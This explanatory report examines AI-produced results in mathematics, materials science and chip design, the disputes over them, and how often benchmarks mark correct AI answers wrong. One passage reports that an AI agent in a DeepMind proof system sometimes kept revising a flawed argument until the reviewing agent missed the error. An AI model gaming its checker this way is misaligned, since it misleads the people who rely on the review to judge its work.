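Anyone who can multiply fractions can check the table. Checking the determinant means expanding an expression built from nine derivatives and confirming that every term cancels except −2, which is tedious by hand but routine for a computer algebra program. These two calculations are enough to check the whole claim, so readers don't need to know how the model found the formulas.

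A long proof has no such shortcut, because its steps rely on earlier steps and on theorems from other papers, and one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. Some counterexamples are just as hard to check. The unit distance conjecture, for example, is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit. No single arrangement could refute it, so the model had to prove a result about infinitely many arrangements.

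Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes Lean, said the counterexample had passed a Lean check by the time he woke the next morning. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, also quotes Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge. Mathew accepted that the result was correct but wished somebody could "tell a story" about it. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that David Speyer soon gave such an account, explaining on 23 July that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Gao then used that idea to construct new counterexamples.

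It is less clear in this case that belief in the Jacobian Conjecture kept people from looking for a counterexample. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a monograph on the conjecture, had reported in the 1990s that some specialists suspected it was false for large numbers of variables. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he responded to Alpöge's counterexample by working out how a person could have found one.

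The conjecture is now known to be false in every dimension three and above, because adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to higher dimensions. It is true in dimension one. Dimension two is still open, as *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) noted in November.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In the same July interview, Buzzard said that AI models could not yet produce a delicate proof of 150 pages, because they tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. Seven weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a 166-page one. (Buzzard was talking about the models of the time, so he may have been right when he spoke.)

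The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. According to OpenAI's proof, it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean.

Expert opinion had shifted before any AI system was used on the problem. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, said that nobody believed in such a singularity ten years ago. That began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found evidence of a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

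Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa later developed an unusual method that stacks infinitely many smooth flows to produce a singularity. Their method needed an outside force to drive the fluid. The prize problem requires that force to be smooth, but their combined force was not. The AI systems seem to have found a way to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The belief that flows stay smooth may once have discouraged people from looking for a singularity, but these two mathematicians had overcome it without AI.

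Mathematicians accept the proof but have learned little from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (22 September 2026) reported that few mathematicians think it is wrong, mainly because the Lean version passes. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research, complained that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

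Their complaint is about explanation, and a Lean check cannot resolve it. After the check, people only need to confirm that the statement in the code means the same as the prize problem, which is far less work than reading 166 pages.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working with Alpöge on related problems, called OpenAI's paper terribly written. He also called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, although by 22 August the pair had a Lean-checked proof about the Euler equations. He suspects that OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using their proofs or prompts.

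### The exponential time hypothesis

In the problem known as 3-SAT, a computer must set *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition involves at most three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or D is on". Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, but researchers had found methods that take roughly 1.3ⁿ. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that no method can bring the 1.3 arbitrarily close to 1.

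On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks slowly. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.97 for a million switches and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ switches. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this kind gain nothing on 3-SAT in general below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can therefore test the claim by timing the program, so the evidence has to be a proof.

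AFP (2026) interviewed three leading researchers just after the announcements. Paturi was surprised. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent specialist who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated. His doubt is the clearest evidence against the idea that everyone's belief kept people from looking for a counterexample, because even with his open scepticism no person found the algorithm. But one sceptic can't search as widely as a whole field, and hundreds of other papers assumed the hypothesis, so the researchers who wrote them had little reason to attack it.

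All three are helping to organise an independent review, which does not seem to have reached a published verdict yet. Both companies released Lean versions. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's version proves a slightly weaker running time than its paper claims, but this is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported that three outside experts had spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable, but that nobody had yet read all of the material. It also reported that academics criticised OpenAI for choosing the experts itself.

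In November, Brunner and colleagues stated flatly that the hypothesis is false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) said only that the two preprints "claim to refute" it. Both positions are reasonable while the review is under way, and the second is a request for more evidence rather than a rejection of the claim.

Some early predictions about the damage were probably too gloomy. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, as NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported. Such papers typically prove that if the exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve some problem faster than a certain speed. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results still hold, in slightly weaker form, under an older hypothesis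 from 1990, which the new algorithm does not contradict. For example, for the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network once, the exponential time hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of *n* to any power below one half, such as 0.499.

Results that depended on fine differences in the exponent are weakened more. Lokshtanov himself had shown, with Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh, that some problems need an exponent of about *k* log *k*, where *k* measures one feature of the problem. The older hypothesis is too coarse to distinguish *k* log *k* from *k*.

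### A rejected proof with a sound strategy

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which some AI agents write arguments and others review them. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, gave it a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems about groups. The system rejected its own proof, but Lackenby saw something in it worth saving.

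Mathematicians can define a group by listing generators and the equations, or relations, that the generators obey. One generator *a* with the single relation *a*⁵ = 1 gives a group of five elements. Without the relation, the powers of *a* never repeat and the group is infinite. The question was whether every finite group has a definition like this, in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite.

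The system assigned one team of agents to prove the statement and another to refute it. The first draft was a proof, which the system had labelled incorrect because a reviewing agent had found a flaw. Lackenby read it anyway and saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". When he read the reviewer's objection, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, which showed that the answer to the question is yes, and Lackenby generalised it.

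The reviewing agent was right to reject the proof, since the gap was real. But it was checking whether the proof was complete, while Lackenby was also judging whether the idea could work. A verdict of "incorrect" alone would not have distinguished this draft from a worthless one. The reviewer's explanation of the flaw let Lackenby repair it. He thinks the system works best when the user knows the area, and a less experienced user might well have thrown the draft away. The system's developers reported this case, and they also say that other users found the system less helpful.

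Zheng and colleagues also report the opposite failure. When an agent cannot fix a flawed argument, it sometimes keeps revising until the reviewing agent misses the error. They call this relatively rare, but say that people also find such arguments hard to untangle.

### Fluent writing and correct mathematics

Mathematicians have long used the quality of the writing as a quick test of whether a proof deserves their time. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. He warned that people may accept wrong arguments because they look rigorous. Zheng and colleagues noticed the same problem with typesetting, which mathematicians tend to associate with careful reasoning,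 so their system labels its output a working document and adds notes in the margin.

Experts found the paper containing the Navier–Stokes proof almost unreadable, but it seems to be correct. Readers who judge proofs by the quality of the prose therefore risk rejecting correct ones as well as accepting incorrect ones.

Wood points out that the unit distance result gives no information about the times when an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. She expects it will often be easier for these systems to convince people than to find a correct argument, and she thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this. Checking every proof attempt by hand is impractical. Zheng and colleagues estimate that an AI system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it.

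## When scientists doubted an AI discovery, who turned out to be right?

Between 2023 and 2026, scientists who doubted AI discoveries in materials science and mathematics were right more often when they questioned whether the results were new than when they questioned whether they were correct. The results were usually real, but the people announcing them had overstated them. In at least one case the doubter was wrong: a chemist distrusted his own model, then found that the reference data were wrong. One dispute, over computer chip design, has never had a test that both sides accept.

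### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published a paper by Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues about the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its software proposed recipes for compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. If a recipe failed, the software suggested another. Szymanski and colleagues reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the 41 as novel.

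Those successes depended on how the software read the X-ray measurements. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. The software compared each measured pattern with the one expected from the target compound and estimated how much of the target the powder contained.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected publicly within days. He and a group that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton then went through the patterns for all the reported successes. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the matches between pattern and compound were poor. Their more interesting objection was that the calculations assumed each element keeps to its own positions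 in the crystal, but in a hot furnace two similar metals often mix at random over the same positions. The mixed crystal has a very similar pattern but lacks some weak peaks that the ordered one would have. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

Ceder replied at the time that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but that the paper's purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The formal response came more than two years later, in 2026, when Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had reanalysed the patterns by hand. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026)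 gives the amended total as 36 compounds from 57 targets, which lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%.

The authors conceded the point about novelty, writing that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The critics were therefore right that the paper had not demonstrated the discovery of 41 new materials.

It is less settled whether the software identified the compounds correctly. The researchers checked their own work, though reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication, and they confirmed 36 of the software's identifications, or nine in ten. But the correction notice does not mention disorder, in which a crystal's metals are mixed up. A disordered crystal can still produce a pattern that matches the target well, so the confirmations don't directly answer the critics' estimate that two-thirds of the compounds were already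 known.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

On the same day, *Nature* published *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), about a Google DeepMind system called GNoME. Two GNoME researchers also worked on the A-Lab paper, and news reports often ran the two projects together. GNoME predicted materials rather than making them. Its neural network proposed crystals and estimated their energy, and a slower physics-based calculation checked the promising ones. A crystal counted as stable if no mixture of competing compounds with the same overall composition had a lower energy.

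GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the crystals already on record. About 381,000 remained stable when the researchers also compared the new structures with one another. DeepMind publicised the result as the equivalent of nearly 800 years of knowledge.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* summarises their verdict as little evidence that the candidates were novel, credible and useful all at once. Many were trivial variations on known materials, such as a familiar structure with one element swapped for its neighbour in the periodic table. Thousands contained rare radioactive elements, which made them unsuitable for batteries or solar cells. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the proposed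 compositions were generally credible, and they did not say that the calculations were wrong. They expected the list to include some striking compounds, though they had not found any.

Google stood by the paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, 736 by the paper's count. That is good evidence that GNoME can predict crystals that exist, but 736 is about 0.2% of the 381,000 on the list, and chemists had made those because they were interesting or easy to make. The figure is little evidence about the rest of the list, and none about usefulness. On the evidence so far, Cheetham and Seshadri were right that a long list of stable structures is a set of candidates for discovery, and the word "discovered" was premature.

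Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystals with requested properties, had both of the A-Lab's problems. When its developers had one of its proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, made in the laboratory, the two metals turned out to be mixed. Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that chemists had reported the same disordered compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites his paper, "MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset".

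### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. The problems came from Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website.

Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot. His site lists a problem as open if he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he did not know about. Weil deleted the post. The evidence was conclusive because anyone could read the proofs in the older papers.

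Bloom rejected Weil's mistaken claim about who had solved the problems, but he valued the search itself. Metz, in *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*, quotes him calling it "surprising and useful". One of the papers was in German, and Bloom said he would never have found it on his own. The answers were correct, and GPT-5 had done real work to find them.

The same objection was weaker three months later. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an Erdős problem with no known solution, then checked the proof with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in a formal language. Some experts said the solution was not very different from earlier human work. That may be true, but a proof that uses an old method can still be new, unlike one copied from a 1970s journal.

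Bloom told Metz that he had seen no evidence that AI could generate ideas that people couldn't, and that he would be surprised if it happened soon. Four months later he helped write the explanation of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. It is unclear whether the disproof refutes his view, since his co-author Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people could have found the counterexample too.

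### First Proof and the withdrawn solution

First Proof, which began in February 2026, was designed to avoid the problem of hidden literature. Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, published ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers but had not published them, and the proofs they posted stayed encrypted for about a week while AI companies and amateurs tried the questions.

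OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the ten questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that, based on expert feedback, six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. After the organisers released their proofs and comments and other mathematicians examined the attempts, OpenAI said it now believed its solution to the second problem was wrong. The other five still looked correct.

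OpenAI, with expert help, had judged an incorrect proof to be probably correct. The doubters could compare the attempt with a known proof, which people checking a truly open problem can't do. Google DeepMind also claimed to have solved six of the ten problems, some of them different from OpenAI's. The experts it consulted disagreed about whether one of its proofs was complete, even though the proof was short and they had several days to check it.

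### Google's chip floorplans

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a program that arranges the parts of a computer chip. The hardest parts to arrange are the macros, large blocks such as memory. The program put them down one at a time, learning from a score that it received at the end:

$$\text{score} = -(\text{wire length}) - \lambda\,(\text{congestion}) - \gamma\,(\text{density}).$$

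The constants λ and γ set how much crowded wiring and crowded components count against the layout. The program first trained on other chip blocks, a stage called pre-training. According to the paper, it then took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on every key measure, and Google used it for a generation of its own AI chips.

The layouts looked odd, with macros scattered where an engineer would have lined them up, but the serious critics questioned the comparison rather than the appearance. Engineers already had other automatic methods, including commercial software and simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer bad ones over time. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method as far as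 they could and ran it on public designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool usually did better. Andrew Kahng had praised the Google paper in a 2021 *Nature* commentary, which he retracted in 2023.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had skipped the pre-training, given the program far less computing power and stopped before it finished learning. The test designs also used older manufacturing technology than Google's chips. These complaints are substantial, since a program that learns from experience will do worse without it. The critics fairly answered that Google's own test blocks were secret, so no outsider could repeat the published experiment.

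*Nature* investigated the dispute and in 2024 let the paper stand, with an addendum about the method. Google has also manufactured several generations of chips with layouts from the program. This shows that the layouts work, but a commercial tool's layouts might have been as good or better, and nobody has built those chips to compare. Both sides also had a stake in the result, since Google was defending its own research and Igor Markov, another prominent critic, worked for a company that sells chip-design software. To settle the matter, researchers would have to run the fully trained program and the best alternatives on the same modern designs, with data that both sides can inspect.

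### The counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then translated each argument into Lean.

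Some objections were about credit. The result on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces relies on an argument that the paper presented as original. Scientific American reports that the argument first appeared in a 2016 paper by a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator. Miller thought the lack of credit pointed to research misconduct. He objected to the claim of originality, so the bound on how tightly the balls fit could still be correct.

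A critic named Nielsen went further and disputed the correctness of another of the ten, the disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. On 13 September theHigherGeometer (2026) posted part of Nielsen's abstract on the social network Mathstodon. In it, Nielsen called the disproof invalid, identified two independent ways in which the construction failed across 37,000 lines of published Lean code, and reported formalising both in Lean without errors, concluding that the conjecture "remains open".

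Two sets of Lean code thus seemed to support opposite conclusions. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, so the fact that both compiled could not settle the dispute. The disagreement had to be about whether one of the statements meant what its author said it meant.

The conjecture, which Alain Connes proposed in the early 1980s, is about how much information about a group is kept when mathematicians turn it into a kind of algebra called a group von Neumann algebra. The hours on a four-hour clock form a group of four elements, and so do the settings of a pair of on-off switches. Every move in the second group undoes itself, unlike in the first, yet both groups have the same algebra. Connes conjectured that different groups could not have the same algebra if they were infinite and satisfied two conditions, ICC and property (T), which exclude such simple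 examples. Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI's construction.

Better evidence comes from a different counterexample in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026). Shuoxing Zhou found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. He builds both of his groups from the same two pieces. *D* consists of elements that give zero when added to themselves, and *H* is a group that rearranges *D*. The two groups differ only in the rule *H* follows to rearrange *D*.

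The algebra keeps track of how *H* moves the points of a space related to *D*, and of the probabilities on that space, but it ignores how to add the points. Each point is a pair (*z*, *y*). For the elements *q* of *H* where the rules differ, the first and second rules are

$$(z,\,y)\mapsto(qz,\;y), \qquad (z,\,y)\mapsto(qz,\;y+R(qz)-R(z)),$$

where *R* is a fixed quadratic function. Now relabel every point (*z*, *y*) as (*z*, *y* + *R*(*z*)). The second rule sends the relabelled point to (*qz*, *y* + *R*(*qz*)), because the two copies of *R*(*z*) cancel. That is exactly the new label of (*qz*, *y*), the place to which the first rule sends the original point. The two rules are therefore the same up to a change of labels, and the algebras are the same. But a quadratic function does not respect addition, so the relabelling does not turn one group into the other. Zhou proves separately that no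 other relabelling does, and that both groups meet Connes's two conditions. Those parts are longer and rely on published theorems.

OpenAI's construction uses the same principle but is closer to the clock and the switches. It keeps *H* the same and uses two versions of *D*. In one, adding any element to itself gives zero, while in the other, some elements have to be added four times to reach zero. Zhou describes this construction as a valid counterexample.

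If Zhou's proof is correct, the abstract's last sentence is wrong regardless of whether OpenAI's code is sound, because this second proof settles the conjecture. There are reasons to trust his paper. He reorganised and checked the argument himself, another mathematician read it closely, and three professors commented on it. Zhou used Lean only for selected steps, and *Lean Pool* (2026) lists a conditional formalization of his counterexample, which takes some results as given. Since Zhou also used an OpenAI model, the two proofs could in principle share a mistake, but the step they have in common is short enough to check by hand.

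None of this answers Nielsen's two specific objections, and the formal code could be defective even if the argument on paper is correct. Still, the evidence favours the view that the conjecture is false and that Nielsen was wrong to call it open.

The counterexample probably surprised specialists less than it would have in 1982. Zhou explains that they had come to think the original conjecture was too broad, because mathematicians had since found many more groups with property (T). Cyril Houdayer has formulated a narrower version about the groups that first inspired Connes, and neither counterexample refutes it.

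### The boiling points in the reference database

Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, had a model that predicted the boiling points of molecules. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that its predictions kept disagreeing with a widely used reference database that dates back more than 75 years. Pios assumed the model was wrong until he looked up the original measurements and found that the errors were in the database. The model's predictions also led him to a typing mistake in an older paper, and to bad measurements from about a century ago that modern reference works had copied.

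His assumption was sensible, since a curated database is usually more reliable than a new model. It was still a false rejection, though private and temporary, and it is known only because Pios told the story afterwards. The report doesn't give the number of disagreements with the database in which the model was wrong, so the case can't show how often a chemist should side with the model.

If Pios had only scored the model against the database, the model would have lost marks for correct answers. He found the errors because the database recorded published measurements that he could go back and check.

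### What the good objections checked

The objections that held up were specific enough for a hostile reader to check. Leeman and colleagues named the compounds and the patterns, and Bloom could point to papers. Novelty is the easiest claim to attack because one earlier publication refutes it, while showing that a material or a proof is wrong can take months. This may partly explain why doubters did better on novelty, and it makes their success there weak evidence of how well they judge correctness.

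They also disputed only the part of the claim that they had tested. Bloom denied that GPT-5 had solved the problems but granted that its search was valuable. Nielsen, by contrast, used two alleged flaws in one construction to draw a conclusion in the abstract about the conjecture itself. That conclusion does not follow even if both flaws are real, because a failed proof does not settle the question, and in this case another proof already existed.

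A failed attempt to reproduce a result is strong evidence against it only if the attempt closely follows the original method. The San Diego group's chip experiments would have been much harder to dismiss if they had included the pre-training, and Google could have made that easier by releasing its test blocks. The same caution applies when AI systems try to reproduce results. Qazinform also reports a study by SAI Labs in which AI agents tried to reproduce the main claims of papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight. Some of the papers are probably wrong, but an agent can also fail because it ran the experiment badly, and the count does not separate these two causes.

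## How often are correct AI answers marked wrong?

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with official answers. Each benchmark produces hundreds of graded answers, so researchers can count how often correct ones are marked wrong. In 2026 physicists reviewed 250 answers from a leading AI model that had been marked wrong on four physics benchmarks, and blamed the model for only 12. Most of the other rejections came from faulty questions, wrong official answers and software that could not recognise equivalent formulas. These faults can affect conventional answers too, and rejections of unconventional answers are much harder to count.

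### The re-graded physics benchmarks

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026) wanted to know why AI models scored badly on physics tests when physicists found them capable in practice. They took six benchmarks and kept only text questions with a definite final answer. They then ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the benchmarks and collected the questions where the grader rejected every attempt. The model had one attempt per question on two of these four benchmarks and up to five on the other two.

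Physics PhD students then read each question, the official answer, the model's answer and an AI system's preliminary review, and sorted the rejections by cause. A benchmark error means the question or the official answer is defective. A grader error means both are sound, but the grader rejected a correct answer. A model error means the model was wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
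|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The first three benchmarks draw on public material such as exercises and examinations, and the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 rejections on them to the benchmark or the grader. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions written by specialists.

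Of the 238 cases in the table, only the 95 grader errors are clearly correct answers that a grader rejected. The reviewers recorded a benchmark error whenever the question or official answer was defective, regardless of the model's answer, and a defective question may have no right answer. Ansari and colleagues write that the model was correct in many of the benchmark-error cases, but they give no count.

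Sometimes the model was plainly right. One question called for an electron's time of flight but gave no distance or speed. The official answer was 33 nanoseconds, while the model's answer was that the information was insufficient. Another question called for a ratio of two quantities that can never be negative, yet the official answer was −√2. The model's answer was 2 − √2, which also follows from the algebra in the official solution.

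The table also allows a rough estimate of the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that a grader rejects. PRISM-Physics had 74 sound questions. Its grader accepted the model's answers to 26, and the reviewers found that the other 48 were also correct, which gives a false rejection rate of 65%. The same calculation gives 48% for PHYBench, and about 4% for both UGPhysics and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. These figures assume that the accepted answers were correct, which the reviewers did not check. The rate per attempt was probably higher on PHYBench and Humanity's Last Exam, because the model could try again after a false rejection.

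The main difference is how the graders work. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use fixed rules to compare formulas, while the other two use a language model for at least part of the grading. In one PHYBench question, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the official answer was √6*P*/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the grader gave the answer no credit.

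### Higher scores on fewer questions

Ansari and colleagues removed or repaired the defective questions and retested the models, using a language model as the grader on all six benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original score | Questions | Corrected score | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 100 | 90.2% | 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 100 | 94.6% | 74 |
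| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 100 | 92.1% | 82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 47.3% | 202 | 78.7% | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 50 | 87.2% | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 70 | 87.5% | 54 |

The two scores in each row cover different sets of questions, so the gap between them is not simply the marks the model had unfairly lost. The correction on PRISM-Physics is convincing because dropping the 26 defective questions could have raised the score to 18% at most. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from a grader that recognised correct answers.

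On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, dropping questions could explain the whole rise in the score. The model's original 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 correct answers. If all of those were among the 116 questions that remained, the model would have scored 82% on them without any change in the grading, which is higher than its corrected score. The result therefore depends on whether the 86 dropped questions were really defective.

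Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 rejections from Humanity's Last Exam, and in 13 cases one blamed the benchmark while the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. In 22 of 196 cases (11%) across all four benchmarks, the two reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault. The AI system's preliminary review may also have influenced them, and the published comparison does not isolate that effect.

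The reviewers also looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. A strong model gets most sound questions right, so defective questions are overrepresented among its failures. If a model never made a mistake, reviewers would blame the benchmark or the grader for every rejection, even if only one question in a hundred was defective. The 95% share of rejections that were not the model's fault therefore doesn't measure the overall quality of the benchmarks, and a weaker model would have produced a lower share.

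Experts examined questions from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt whether or not the model had failed them. They found defects in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and liquids, and in 21 of 56 in CritPt, which has research-style problems. A CritPt question about a magnetic model, for example, did not say which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The experts usually repaired such questions by adding the missing assumption. They tried not to make the physics easier, but an added assumption may still help a model that would otherwise have overlooked it.

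CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own, usually with one specialist per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers before any question was repaired, far above the 32.3% that the testing company Artificial Analysis had reported on the full set. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from the grading. This is plausible, but Artificial Analysis publishes only total scores, so outsiders can't compare the two sets of verdicts question by question. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 CritPt problems, and its newer Fable 5.1 model then averaged 88.4%.

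The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* made the improvement look larger by putting the original 32% on CritPt beside a corrected 94.4%. The 32% is an average over attempts, while the 94.4% is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in four attempts. The article did warn that the two figures came from different sets of questions.

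Some rejections remained sound after all the corrections. One question asked for the sum of three numbers that come up in particle physics. In all four attempts the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals rather than the numbers themselves.

### Mathematics, code and Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. The physics reviewers found a higher share of faults, with 86 defective questions, or 43% of the text questions.

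Epoch AI, a research institute, corrected its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark in June 2026. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. This figure does not show how many correct answers the old version had rejected, since models may also have answered some of the faulty problems incorrectly.

Code benchmarks run tests on a model's program instead of comparing it with an official answer. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to fix real software faults. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of the audited tasks (82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test written around one programmer's repair can reject a program that fixes the same fault in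 an unusual way.

### How much of this is about unusual answers?

A correct response will be marked wrong if the official answer is wrong or the grader cannot simplify a fraction, however conventional the response is. Such errors are not evidence that people or programs distrust unconventional answers. The physics benchmarks did not require the model to follow a particular derivation, so reaching the expected answer in an unusual way did not lower its score.

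An unusual answer could still lose marks by contradicting an official answer that repeated a common belief. At least one question in the physics review fits this description. Students learn that a weight on a spring settles fastest at a particular level of friction, called critical damping. A UGPhysics question asked whether a weight with less friction could ever return to its resting position sooner. The official answer was no, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered yes. The reviewer judged the model correct, because critical damping is the quickest way to settle without overshooting. A weight with less friction can reach the resting position earlier, but it then swings past.

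Ansari and colleagues counted this as a benchmark error, in the same category as arithmetic slips and missing data. They had no separate category for unconventional answers, so the review cannot show what share of the 238 faulty rejections involved such answers.

### Mathematicians and programs that grade proofs

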